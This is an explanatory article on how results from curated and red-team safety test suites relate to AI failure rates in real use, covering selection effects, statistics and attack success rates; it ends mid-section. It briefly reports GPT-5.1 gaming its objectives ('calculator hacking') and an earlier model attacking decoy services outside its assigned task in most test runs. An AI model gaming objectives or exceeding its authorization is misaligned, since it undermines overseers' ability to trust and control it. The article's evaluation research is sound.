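# What Results on Curated and Red-Team Test Suites Say About AI Failure Rates in Real Use

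## What a pass rate measures and what a failure rate in use is

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test each new model before release. Much of that testing uses test suites, which are fixed sets of prompts or tasks with a rule for judging the responses. The pass rate is the share of items on which the model behaves acceptably, and the suite failure rate is one minus the pass rate. Developers publish these figures in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release.

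The deployment failure rate is the share of real uses in which the model fails, by a stated definition of failure. Outsiders seldom see both this rate and a test-suite failure rate for the same model, but they can for GPT-5.2, which ran in ChatGPT from December 2025. On OpenAI's suite of difficult prompts about sexual content, the model responded safely 96.1% of the time, a failure rate of 3.9%. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares that figure with a count from ChatGPT conversations after release, which found 88.7 unsafe replies per 100,000, or about 0.09%. The suite failure rate was about 44 times the rate in use. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the suite failure rate fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in use rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

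A user who sees only the 96% can conclude that the model sometimes produces disallowed sexual content, and that it did so on about one in 26 of these test prompts. This doesn't mean that one in 26 replies will break the rules in that user's own conversations, or across all users' conversations. A regulator who compares the two models can conclude that GPT-5.2 did better on this suite, but not that the public met fewer failures after the upgrade. In this case, the number of failures the public met went up.

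### Kinds of suite

Most suites are curated, meaning that people deliberately wrote, generated or picked the items. The simplest kind is a list of requests that the developer's rules forbid, with a check that the model declines them. Such a list can cover every rule, including rules that users rarely test, but it becomes less useful as models improve. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that its recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard set of disallowed requests and that the set no longer showed small improvements, so the company built a harder one.

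Red-team suites come from people or programs trying to make a model fail. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models generated synthetic prompts designed to break the refusals of earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, so OpenAI could check whether the new model also resisted attacks it had not trained on. A suite like this is good for finding weaknesses and confirming that a repair has held. The older models did worse on it, as one would expect, since the prompts exist because similar ones had worked against those models.

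Developers also build suites from logs of real use. Examples include OpenAI's harder replacement set, the Production Benchmarks, and a set of conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. Real users wrote these prompts, so the wording is realistic, but the selection is not representative of typical use. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI described the Production Benchmarks conversations as representative of production data. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it called them "challenging examples from production data" and warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The later description is accurate, since OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models were getting wrong.

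One system card can report results on several such test sets. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* listed a standard refusal set, a more difficult challenge set, and a set of harmless prompts that an overcautious model might refuse, such as how to "kill" a Python process. It also used toxic conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. For each category of harm, it took the 200 conversations whose last user message scored highest on an automatic toxicity measure. Each percentage is calculated over a different set of prompts, and none of those sets represents ordinary use. Anthropic likewise reports high rates of harmless responses by Claude Opus 5 to single harmful requests, but most of what people type into a chatbot is not a harmful request.

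Williams and colleagues distinguish two goals of testing. Developers want to know how a model responds under stress, in situations that almost never arise, and they want to know which failures will occur after release and how often. The suites described above are much better suited to the first goal than to the second.

### Two averages over the same failures

A little notation makes the difference exact. Let x stand for an input, which may be a single prompt or a whole conversation up to the user's latest message. Let f(x) be the chance that the model fails on x. It is a chance because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Let q(x) be the share of the suite that x makes up, and p(x) the share of real use. Then:

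suite failure rate = Σ q(x) f(x)

deployment failure rate = Σ p(x) f(x)

Both sums average the same f over all possible inputs and differ only in their weights. The weights p are the deployment distribution, which gives the relative frequency of each input a model receives in real use, in a stated product over a stated period.

Subtracting the suite failure rate from the deployment failure rate gives Σ (p(x) − q(x)) f(x). This gap is zero if q matches p, or if the mismatch is unrelated to failure, meaning that the inputs the suite over-represents are on average as failure-prone as the rest. If the suite includes every kind of input found in use, the gap equals the covariance, across the suite, between f(x) and the ratio p(x)/q(x). Methods for reweighting suite results depend on the same ratio. Developers fill suites with inputs that are rare in use and likely to cause failures, which tends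 to make the covariance negative and the suite rate higher than the deployment rate. The gap can also be positive. If a model has a common everyday fault and the suite contains no prompts that trigger it, the fault raises only the deployment rate.

The value of f(x) depends on a judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. Williams and colleagues used another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, which labeled only the last reply in each conversation. A judge's mistakes matter far more when failures are rare. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 1,000. On a test suite, this would raise a 4% failure rate to about 4.1%. In ordinary traffic, it would add about 100 false cases per 100,000 replies, more than the measured rate for sexual content. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation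 and Science, a group of ten governmental members, advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. A check on suite prompts alone would not show how the judge performs on ordinary traffic.

Using the same f in both sums assumes that the model behaves the same way in testing and in use. It may not, because OpenAI runs its Production Benchmarks without the product's added safeguards, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. Evaluators use the term external validity for whether test results carry over to real conditions. Errors in f and q both reduce external validity, but they need different remedies.

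An estimand is the quantity in the world that a measurement is meant to estimate. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) borrow a framework from clinical trials and ask evaluators to fix the metric, the population, the way of acquiring and handling the data, and the way of combining the results before they measure anything. The figure of 88.7 per 100,000 depends on a choice for each of the four. The metric is a label from a GPT-5 judge. The population is ChatGPT traffic from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, excluding temporary chats, enterprise accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. The data are a sample of about 200,000 conversations between December 11, 2025 and January 31, 2026. The results are combined into a rate per reply, which would differ from a rate per conversation or per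 user.

The relevant population also differs between regulators and users. A regulator may care about p for the whole product, while a user's own p depends on what they use the model for. A novelist who drafts love scenes with the model has a very different p from an accountant, and neither matches the product-wide average.

### A worked example

Suppose that a chatbot has two sorts of use. Everyday use makes up 99.9% of traffic and fails 0.01% of the time. Sensitive use makes up 0.1% and fails 5% of the time. The deployment failure rate is

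0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00015,

or about 15 failures per 100,000 uses. Everyday use contributes ten of the 15, although any single everyday request is very safe, because there are so many of them.

The developer now assembles a suite in which 80% of the items are sensitive. The failure rate on this suite is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.0001, or 4.0%, so the developer reports that 96% of responses are safe. Both rates are correct, but the suite rate is about 267 times the deployment rate.

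Next the developer retrains the model. The change halves failures in sensitive use and, as a side effect, doubles them in everyday use.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, everyday use | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Failure rate, sensitive use | 5% | 2.5% |
| Suite failure rate (80% sensitive) | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Deployment failure rate, per 100,000 uses | about 15 | about 22 |

The suite failure rate halves, while the deployment failure rate rises by half. Everyday items make up a fifth of the suite, but they fail so rarely that doubling their failures raises the suite rate by only 0.002 percentage points. A developer could not claim that failures had become rarer in use, but could still defend the change on grounds of severity, which neither rate measures. If a sensitive failure means instructions for self-harm and an everyday one means a rude remark, then cutting sensitive failures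 from 5 to 2.5 per 100,000 may be worth ten more everyday failures.

Binette and Reiter call it rank reversal when an evaluation places the worse of two models first. They show that differences in a language-model benchmark's make-up, along dimensions nobody measured, can change how models compare. In the worked example, the unmeasured dimension is the everyday share of traffic, and the retrained model does better on the suite but worse in use.

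### What a confidence interval covers

Careful developers attach a confidence interval to a pass rate. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. For n independent items and a suite failure rate s, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). With 500 items and a failure rate of 4%, the interval runs from about 2.3% to 5.7%. If the developer repeatedly drew fresh sets of 500 items and computed an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

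The confidence interval around a pass rate depends on what the rate is meant to estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a suite as a sample from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions, so the interval allows for the fact that another 500 items from the same source would have given a slightly different score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a model's performance on one fixed benchmark from its performance on all the similar items that the benchmark might have contained. NIST's notice of the report, *New Report*, calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not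 on the wider pool.

Even so, many evaluators leave out the interval, which helps guard against mistaking noise for progress. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for computing such statistics, re-analyzed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

But "similar items" means items from the same source, which has the mix q. In the worked example, raising the suite from 500 to 50,000 items narrows the interval to roughly 3.8% to 4.2%. The deployment failure rate, 0.015%, is outside both the original interval and the narrower one. A larger sample from q gives a more precise estimate of the average under q, but it doesn't reduce the difference between q and p.

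The same arithmetic applies to the deployment rate when the sample comes from real use. If each of the roughly 200,000 conversations sampled for GPT-5.2 supplied one judged reply, a rate of 88.7 per 100,000 means about 177 cases, with an interval of about 76 to 102 per 100,000. For GPT-5.1, with a similar sample, the interval is about 43 to 63. The rise is therefore unlikely to be due to sampling luck, but it could reflect a change in what users asked for, because p can change between releases as well as f.

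When a model passes every item in a suite, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, so we need a separate rule. If the model fails each draw independently with probability θ, the chance of no failures in n draws is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on θ of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 1,000 draws, the limit is about 0.3%, or 300 per 100,000. Lowering it to 15 per 100,000 takes 20,000 draws with no failures.

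The test items have to be drawn independently from the population in question. Twenty rewordings of one scenario provide much less evidence than twenty different scenarios. Suppose the suite in the worked example had 1,000 items, 200 of them about everyday use, and the model passed them all. The upper limit on the everyday failure rate would be 3/200, or 1.5%, but only if those 200 items were a fair sample of everyday use. That limit is a hundred times the example's deployment failure rate of 15 per 100,000.

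GPT-5.1 gave no unsafe responses to OpenAI's difficult prompts about extremism, while Williams and colleagues measured 2.0 unsafe replies per 100,000 in production, based on only about four cases in their sample. The two results do not conflict. To bring the upper limit on the production failure rate down to 2 per 100,000, OpenAI would have needed about 150,000 responses drawn from ChatGPT traffic, none of them unsafe.

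OpenAI makes a similar point about a test on which one of its own models had no failures. Its researchers took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and added two decoy services outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions in the system card that this "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in the real world, because the test covers two decoy services during unusually difficult problems. More runs without an attack would lower the upper limit on Astra's failure rate for those two services, but not for any others.

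## How suites are assembled, and how each choice moves the failure rate

People determine a suite's mix of inputs, q, by deciding what to write, how many items to give each topic, and which candidates to keep. Later, they also decide whether to train a model on similar material. Any of these decisions can change the suite failure rate without changing the rate in use, and some move the suite rate in a known direction.

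### What authors think to write

Test suites mostly cover dangers that their writers have already thought of. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are suites published for comparing models. Of these, 170 (81%) test predefined risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of adversarial prompts. Another 33 search for new instances of risks that researchers already anticipate, and only two look for failures that nobody had foreseen.

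Prompts written to provoke failures raise a suite's failure rate. Suites also omit failures that nobody anticipated, which lowers the rate. For example, GPT-5.1 gamed its objectives in a way that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking and describe as new with that model, so nobody could have written prompts for it in advance.

Suite authors also differ in their interests. Bowman and Dahl (2021) warn in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that experts who write their own test items tend to favor the phenomena their field already studies. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared five open safety benchmarks in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* and found that GretelAI concentrates on privacy, while WildGuardMix emphasizes self-harm. A model that handles privacy well and self-harm badly will look safer on GretelAI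 than on WildGuardMix, and neither score measures how often the model's users raise either subject.

### Equal numbers for each kind of harm

Many designers give every category of harm the same number of prompts. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, has 12 hazard categories with 1,000 prompts each in its official set. The suppliers of the prompts also had to split them evenly between two imagined users (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). Both users are malicious or vulnerable, but one asks directly and the other knows a few simple tricks for misleading a chatbot.

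Using equal numbers of prompts per category lets developers measure failures on rare subjects. If self-harm comes up in one message in 2,000, a random sample of 12,000 messages would contain about six on the subject, far too few to show how the model handles it. With 1,000 prompts on self-harm, a developer can measure a 4% failure rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. But averaging the categories into one figure is a problem, because the average treats all of them as equally common.

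Yu and colleagues show how much this can matter by comparing the refusal rates of Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, on the AIR 2024 benchmark with each topic's share of queries in WildChat.

| Category | Harmful requests not refused | Share of WildChat queries |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% |

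With equal weights for each topic, the model fails to refuse 10.4% of these requests. Weighted by how often each topic comes up, the figure is 15.4%, because sexual content is the most common topic and the model is weak on it. If the model had been strongest on sexual content, equal weights would have overstated the rate. Equal weighting can therefore understate or overstate the rate, and a developer who doesn't know the usage shares can't tell which. Even the 15.4% figure depends on the benchmark's prompts on each topic being as hard as the ones users send.

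### Keeping the prompts that broke a model

The direction is clear when developers collect past failures, as OpenAI did for the suites of production prompts that Williams and colleagues call Challenging Prompts. To see what this does to a failure rate, suppose that 1% of prompts are fragile, meaning that the model fails on them half the time, and that it fails on the other 99% only 1% of the time. Across all prompts, the failure rate is

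0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0149, or about 1.5%.

The developer runs every prompt once and keeps those that failed. On that first run, the kept prompts have a failure rate of 100%, by construction. Only about a third of them are fragile (0.5 out of every 1.49). The other two thirds are ordinary prompts on which the model happened to fail that time. If the developer now runs the same model on the suite again, the expected failure rate is

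0.336 × 0.5 + 0.664 × 0.01 ≈ 0.174, or about 17%.

The rate fell from 100% to 17% even though the model did not change. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Cases selected for an extreme result that was partly due to luck tend to give less extreme results when rerun. If μ is the average failure chance across prompts and σ² is its variance, the expected failure rate on the rerun is μ + σ²/μ, which equals the population rate μ only if every prompt is equally likely to fail.

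A developer who trains a new model and compares its 17% with the old model's 100% would therefore report a large improvement where there was none. A fair comparison uses new runs of both models on the suite, or at least a new run of the old one. A stricter entry rule reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a prompt must fail twice in a row to enter the suite, 96% of the suite is fragile, and the unchanged model still drops from 100% to about 48% on the next run. The stricter suite is also further from ordinary use, where the failure rate is still 1.5%.

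Auditors can make the same mistake when they search for the kind of question a model does worst on. In *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), Repantis, Gawde and Singh gave Claude Haiku 4.5 160 questions that required look-ups in linked tables. They used half of the questions to find patterns in the errors and the other half to check them. Questions with a long chain of look-ups had an error rate 67 points higher than the rest in the first half and 48 points higher in the second. The three largest differences shrank in the second half, while three smaller ones grew, as we would expect if luck had helped put the largest at the top. The six patterns overlap and each half had only 80 questions, so this illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it well.

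### Why the suite is harder on the model it came from

A suite built from one model's failures also distorts comparisons between models. If two models each fail half the time on 1% of prompts and 1% of the time on the rest, their overall failure rates are the same. But the second model's failure rate on a suite built from the first model's failures depends on whether the two share the same fragile prompts.

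| Model tested with fresh runs | Failure rate across all prompts | Failure rate on the suite |
|---|---|---|
| The model that supplied the failures | 1.5% | 17.4% |
| Another model, sharing half of the fragile prompts | 1.5% | 9.4% |
| Another model, sharing none | 1.5% | 1.3% |

All three are equally reliable, yet the suite makes the last one look 13 times safer than the first. Running the prompts again doesn't fix this, because the bias comes from how they were chosen. A system card that compares a new model with the predecessors whose failures shaped the suite therefore favors the new model. OpenAI's attack prompts for GPT-6 Astra may bias the comparison in this way, because OpenAI designed them to break earlier GPT models.

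Researchers first studied the problem on language tasks. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a test of whether one sentence follows from another, annotators wrote examples to fool a particular model but not another person. Phang, Chen and colleagues later ran a range of models on these examples in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). In the two rounds written against a model called RoBERTa-large, most models scored at chance. RoBERTa-large itself scored markedly below chance, because the items had been picked for its mistakes.

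Phang and colleagues drew firmer conclusions from an automatic filter, AFLite, because human annotators had targeted only two of the tested models. AFLite starts from one model's internal representation of each test item. It trains many weak classifiers on random subsets of separate training data, removes the test items that most of them classify correctly, and repeats until few such items remain. Phang and colleagues ran the filter with each of 18 models on four datasets, then tested all 18 on the remaining items.

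Stronger filters generally left harder items. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered the dataset. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. Models almost always fell in the ranking, usually by several places, on a set they had filtered themselves, and none ever rose. Some of the reshuffling was noise, as Phang and colleagues point out. When all the scores are between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places, but that doesn't explain why the filtering model fell so consistently.

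The filter also favored items on which human labelers had disagreed, and some of these may have been mislabeled. Failure-mined safety suites can have a similar problem, because acceptable replies that the judge wrongly flags are counted as failures. The judge in the earlier example wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 1,000. Unless someone checked the flagged replies before adding them to the suite, more than half of the "failures" collected on sexual content would be the judge's errors.

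### Dropping the items that every model passes

Developers also remove items that every model passes, because these no longer separate the models and cost money to run. Bowman and Dahl give a statistical case for harder tests. Going from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but detecting the smaller gain takes about a hundred times as much data.

Pruning a suite by dropping items that all current models pass raises the failure rate even though the models haven't changed. If a model fails 40 of 1,000 items and the developer drops 600 such items, the rate goes from 4% to 10%. This does little harm when comparing current models, since each still has the same number of failures and their ranking stays the same. But it can hide new failures in the next model. Suppose that model fixes 20 of the 40 failures but fails 30 of the dropped items. The failure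 rate on the pruned suite would fall from 10% to 5%, while on the full suite it would have risen from 4% to 5%.

| | Full suite of 1,000 | Pruned suite of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 10% |
| New model | 5% | 5% |

The new model does worse on the full suite, but its failure rate on the pruned suite has halved. If the dropped items resemble everyday use, the pruned suite no longer covers the situations where most failures can arise.

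Bowman and Dahl make this objection to adversarial filtering in general. They argue that it can remove items testing skills the task requires because the filtering model already has those skills. A new model can then rank first by making different mistakes from the filtering model, even if it makes no fewer, because the items that would expose its mistakes have been removed. They also note that any imperfect model would look hopeless on a benchmark made up only of items it gets wrong. They recommend drawing test items from one consistent source, checking the labels more carefully, and making the sets larger or harder. That would deal with the bias from filtering, but a consistent source can still differ from what users send.

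### Removing duplicates

Suites assembled from templates or by imitation often contain the same request many times. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured this duplication in AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests. It compared every pair of items within each collection and counted an item as duplicated if it was similar enough to at least one other. Because there is no agreed similarity threshold, it ran the same comparison on equally large samples of GSM8K, a set of math problems.

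More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 items had a near-copy at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% did at 0.99. At the looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of the math problems. HarmBench had much less duplication. At 0.85, 16% of its items were duplicates, compared with 3.5% of its comparison sample. Requests for harmful help may resemble one another more than math problems do, even when they ask for different things, so the 0.85 figures probably overstate the repetition. That resemblance is a less likely explanation for the near-copies at 0.95 and above.

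Duplicate items make a model look safer if it refuses the repeated request and less safe if it complies. Golchin and Wetter conclude that duplication makes models look safer than they are, which is right only in the first case. In a suite of 100 items, for example, 40 might be copies of one request and 60 distinct. If a model fails six of the distinct items and refuses the repeated request, its failure rate is 6%, and merging the copies raises it to 9.8%. If it complies with the repeated request, the rate is 46%, and merging lowers it to 11.5%. Either way, the suite contains only 61 separate tests, so a confidence interval calculated for 100 independent items will be too narrow.

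Removing duplicates from a suite of prompts taken from logs of real use can make the suite less accurate. If a third of the messages to a homework app are about the same problem, an error on that problem affects a third of the messages, but a deduplicated suite would count it only once. The repetition in the logs is part of p, so a developer who wants to estimate the failure rate in use should leave it in.

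### Reuse after developers have trained against the items

Once a suite is public, developers can tune their models to it, by accident or on purpose. Failure rates on the suite then fall faster than failure rates on new prompts of the same kind. To limit this, MLCommons keeps AILuminate's official prompts confidential, publishes only a tenth of a separate practice set, and holds reserve prompts that it can rotate in to check for overfitting. It also keeps the judge's details secret so that developers can't use the judge to filter their own models' replies.

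Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known test of how much reusing a test set matters. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections on which researchers had been competing for almost ten years. They used the original sources and labeling instructions to collect 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

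Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the models stayed in almost the same order. This is evidence against the idea that tuning to the old test sets explains the lower accuracy on the new ones. If it did, the newest models, which came after the most tuning, should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse could still have caused the same fixed drop in every model's accuracy.

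Recht and colleagues found that how they picked the images had a much larger effect. At least ten workers looked at each candidate image, and its selection frequency was the share who agreed that it showed the named object. The researchers drew three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels. Compared with the original ImageNet set, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the images with the highest frequencies, 3.2 points lower on images with frequencies above 0.7, and 11.8 points lower on images chosen to match the original set's frequencies. The choice of rule changed accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the spread among the modern networks they tested.

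The matched set should have been as easy as the original. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the discrepancy to regression to the mean. A selection frequency based on ten workers is a noisy estimate. Most images in the raw pool were less clear than those in ImageNet, so if a pool image scored 0.75, its score was more likely too high than too low. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but they will land heads only about half the time when flipped again.

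In the simplest version of Engstrom and colleagues' model, with n workers rating each image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set has the intended clarity and the rest resembles the raw pool. Here α and β describe the spread of clarity in the pool. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the matched set resembles the raw pool. Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers rate each image. Ratings averaged 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the replica, although the earlier ratings had put the replica slightly ahead. After they corrected for the noise, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

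A safety team that replaces a leaked suite faces the same problem. To match the old suite's difficulty, the team might look for new prompts on which the old model failed in three of four attempts. Most candidate prompts are easier than that, so many of those selected will have qualified by chance. The new suite will then be easier than intended, and the next model will seem to have improved.

The finding that years of reuse did little harm applies less well to safety suites. ImageNet's users mostly adjusted their methods and checked the score, whereas safety developers often train directly on attacks like the ones in the test. Because this is a stronger form of adaptation, OpenAI's use of an attacker it had kept out of training is informative. A reserve set also tests for this adaptation, if its prompts come from the same draw as the official ones.

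### Why a larger suite does not help

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng gave an identity that covers selection effects of this kind. Take all N uses of a product in some period, and a suite made up of n of them. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome across all N uses, counting a failure as 1 and anything else as 0. Let ρ be the correlation, across the same N uses, between being in the suite and being a failure. Then:

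suite failure rate − deployment failure rate = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

This is exact however the items got into the suite. If the developer draws them at random, ρ is zero on average and typically about 1/√N in size, so the error shrinks in the usual way as the sample grows. If failures are more likely to be included, ρ is positive, and even a small value can cause a large error.

Suppose a product has 100 million uses and a deployment failure rate of 0.015%, as in the earlier worked example, and that 4% of a 500-item suite fails. Solving for ρ gives about 0.007, a correlation most researchers would dismiss. If the developer then collects 50,000 items in the same way and 4% fail again, the square root is ten times smaller, but ρ is ten times larger because a hundred times as many items were chosen with the same preference for failures, so the error is still almost four percentage points.

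Meng's example was a survey of the 2016 US presidential election. He estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. Even a correlation that small made answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, no more informative than a random sample of about 400.

This form of the identity applies to suites taken from real use. For invented prompts, the covariance formula given earlier serves the same purpose. In both cases, the size of the suite matters much less than the rule for selecting prompts. A suite built from past failures has a large correlation by design, and the correlation stays large as more past failures are added.

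## The view that red-team results show failures exist but not how often they occur

If the choice of prompts can change a failure rate this much, one response is to stop treating red-team results as rates. On this view, each red-team example proves that the model can fail in a certain way, but the examples don't show how often users will encounter that failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". They criticize the growing practice of turning red-team results into numbers and comparing them.

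### Examples without a denominator

A red team searches for failures and adapts its approach to what it finds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a key advantage over fixed benchmarks, because the team can look for the worst behavior of one particular system. But because the team adapts, its prompts are not a sample from any population of prompts. A tester who finds a weak spot will send more prompts there, so the share of prompts that cause a failure depends on how soon the tester found it.

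Red teams also tend to stop early. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on how much AI adds to people's ability to do harm, exercises end as soon as harmful content appears. Testers who stopped at the first failure could still estimate a rate if they drew prompts at random from real use. If the first failure came on the 200th prompt, one in 200 would be a reasonable first guess. But red teams don't draw prompts at random, and outsiders seldom learn how many attempts produced no failure.

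In the notation used earlier, an example shows that f(x) is above zero for one input x, so the deployment failure rate is at least p(x)f(x). This lower bound is tiny if users hardly ever send x, and zero if they never do. The red team can measure f(x) by repeating the prompt, but it can't learn p(x) from its own tests.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six early exercises on systems that included GPT-4, Bing Chat and the first two versions of Claude. Crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to one subject because it easily produced harmful output, so subjects that took more effort could go untested. Only one exercise led to the release of a full set of attacks, 38,961 in total. Yet every exercise exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Feffer and colleagues concluded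 that red teaming is worth doing but can't guarantee safety from all angles, since each exercise covers a limited set of weaknesses.

A red team's results also depend on its instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that changing the type of risk named in the instructions shifted the results about as much as changing the model under test. If a team finds few self-harm failures, the model may be robust on that subject, or the instructions may have led the testers to focus on other risks.

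Some decisions require only examples of failures. A developer can repair a failure without knowing how often it occurs. And if a single occurrence would be intolerable, as with working instructions for a weapon of mass destruction, knowing that the model can produce them may be enough to decide what to do.

### The maxim about bugs

Programmers have a similar well-known saying, from Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming*, that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but engineers still want all of them to be right because they don't know in advance which ones users will need.

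Dijkstra was writing about whether a program is correct on every input, not how often it fails. Testing a random sample of the multiplications that users request would not prove the circuit correct, but it would give a good estimate of how often users get a wrong answer. The maxim therefore supports the claim that a passed test doesn't prove safety, but not the stronger claim that testing can't measure how often failures occur.

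The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that passing tests do prove that there are no bugs on the inputs tested. Passing tests don't prove this for language models, because their answers to the same prompt vary.

In the limitations published with its AILuminate benchmark results, MLCommons similarly warns that the tests "only have negative predictive power". A good result means that no critical weaknesses were identified in testing, not that the model is safe. MLCommons adds that experts wrote all the prompts, that none come from real use, and that results vary considerably relative to actual behavior.

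The grades are mostly relative. A grade of "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many violating responses as a reference system, which MLCommons composed from two small open models. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes this as the minimum acceptable level for a general-purpose chatbot, given the state of the art. Only "Excellent" has an absolute threshold, which is that fewer than 0.1% of responses to the benchmark's hazardous prompts are violating. A system could earn a good grade by giving no useful answers, although MLCommons thinks such systems are rare.

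MLCommons and Dijkstra both understate what a clean result can do, according to an argument by Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint from the security firm APIsec. Suppose a model's failure rate on some kind of prompt is either p or half of p, and it passes all 520 items of AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests mentioned earlier. The likelihood ratio, which measures how far a result should shift belief between two hypotheses, is

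((1 − p/2)/(1 − p))⁵²⁰.

If p is 1%, the clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence for the safer hypothesis. If p is 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, which is almost no evidence.

Kaur's calculation weakens the maxim but is little help in estimating the failure rate in real use, because p is the failure rate on independently drawn prompts like those in the suite. Kaur lists resemblance to real use as a separate condition. Kaur agrees with the existence view that one reproduced failure is nearly conclusive evidence that a model can produce a harmful output, while a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't.

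The same reasoning applies when a red team finds no failures. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a failed campaign is nine times as likely against a safe model as against an unsafe one. If the team breaks 85% of safe models too, the ratio falls to 1.5. The team's success rate against unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so that rate alone doesn't show how strongly a failed campaign suggests that a model is safe.

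### What an attack success rate is an estimate of

Most red-team studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals that a judge counts as achieved. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 used ASR. Researchers compare these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a new attack works better than an old one.

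Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, object that such comparisons often lack a clear estimand. Their remedy is a probabilistic threat model, a statement of what the test is about. It has three components:

- a success criterion, s, which settles whether a response to a given request really is undesirable;
- a goal distribution, 𝒟, which gives the relative frequency of each harmful request in the population of interest;
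- the conditions, 𝒞, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

With one attempt per goal, the quantity to estimate is α, the probability that a request drawn from 𝒟 leads to a response that meets criterion s. A real test uses a judge in place of s and a finite list of prompts in place of 𝒟. The observed attack success rate (ASR) is therefore an estimate of α, and it can be a bad one if either the judge or the list is a poor substitute.

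Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. A medical trial would lack it if it compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. The second, measurement validity, is that each test measures the quantity it is meant to measure. Using a larger sample doesn't help meet either requirement.

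### One attempt against 392

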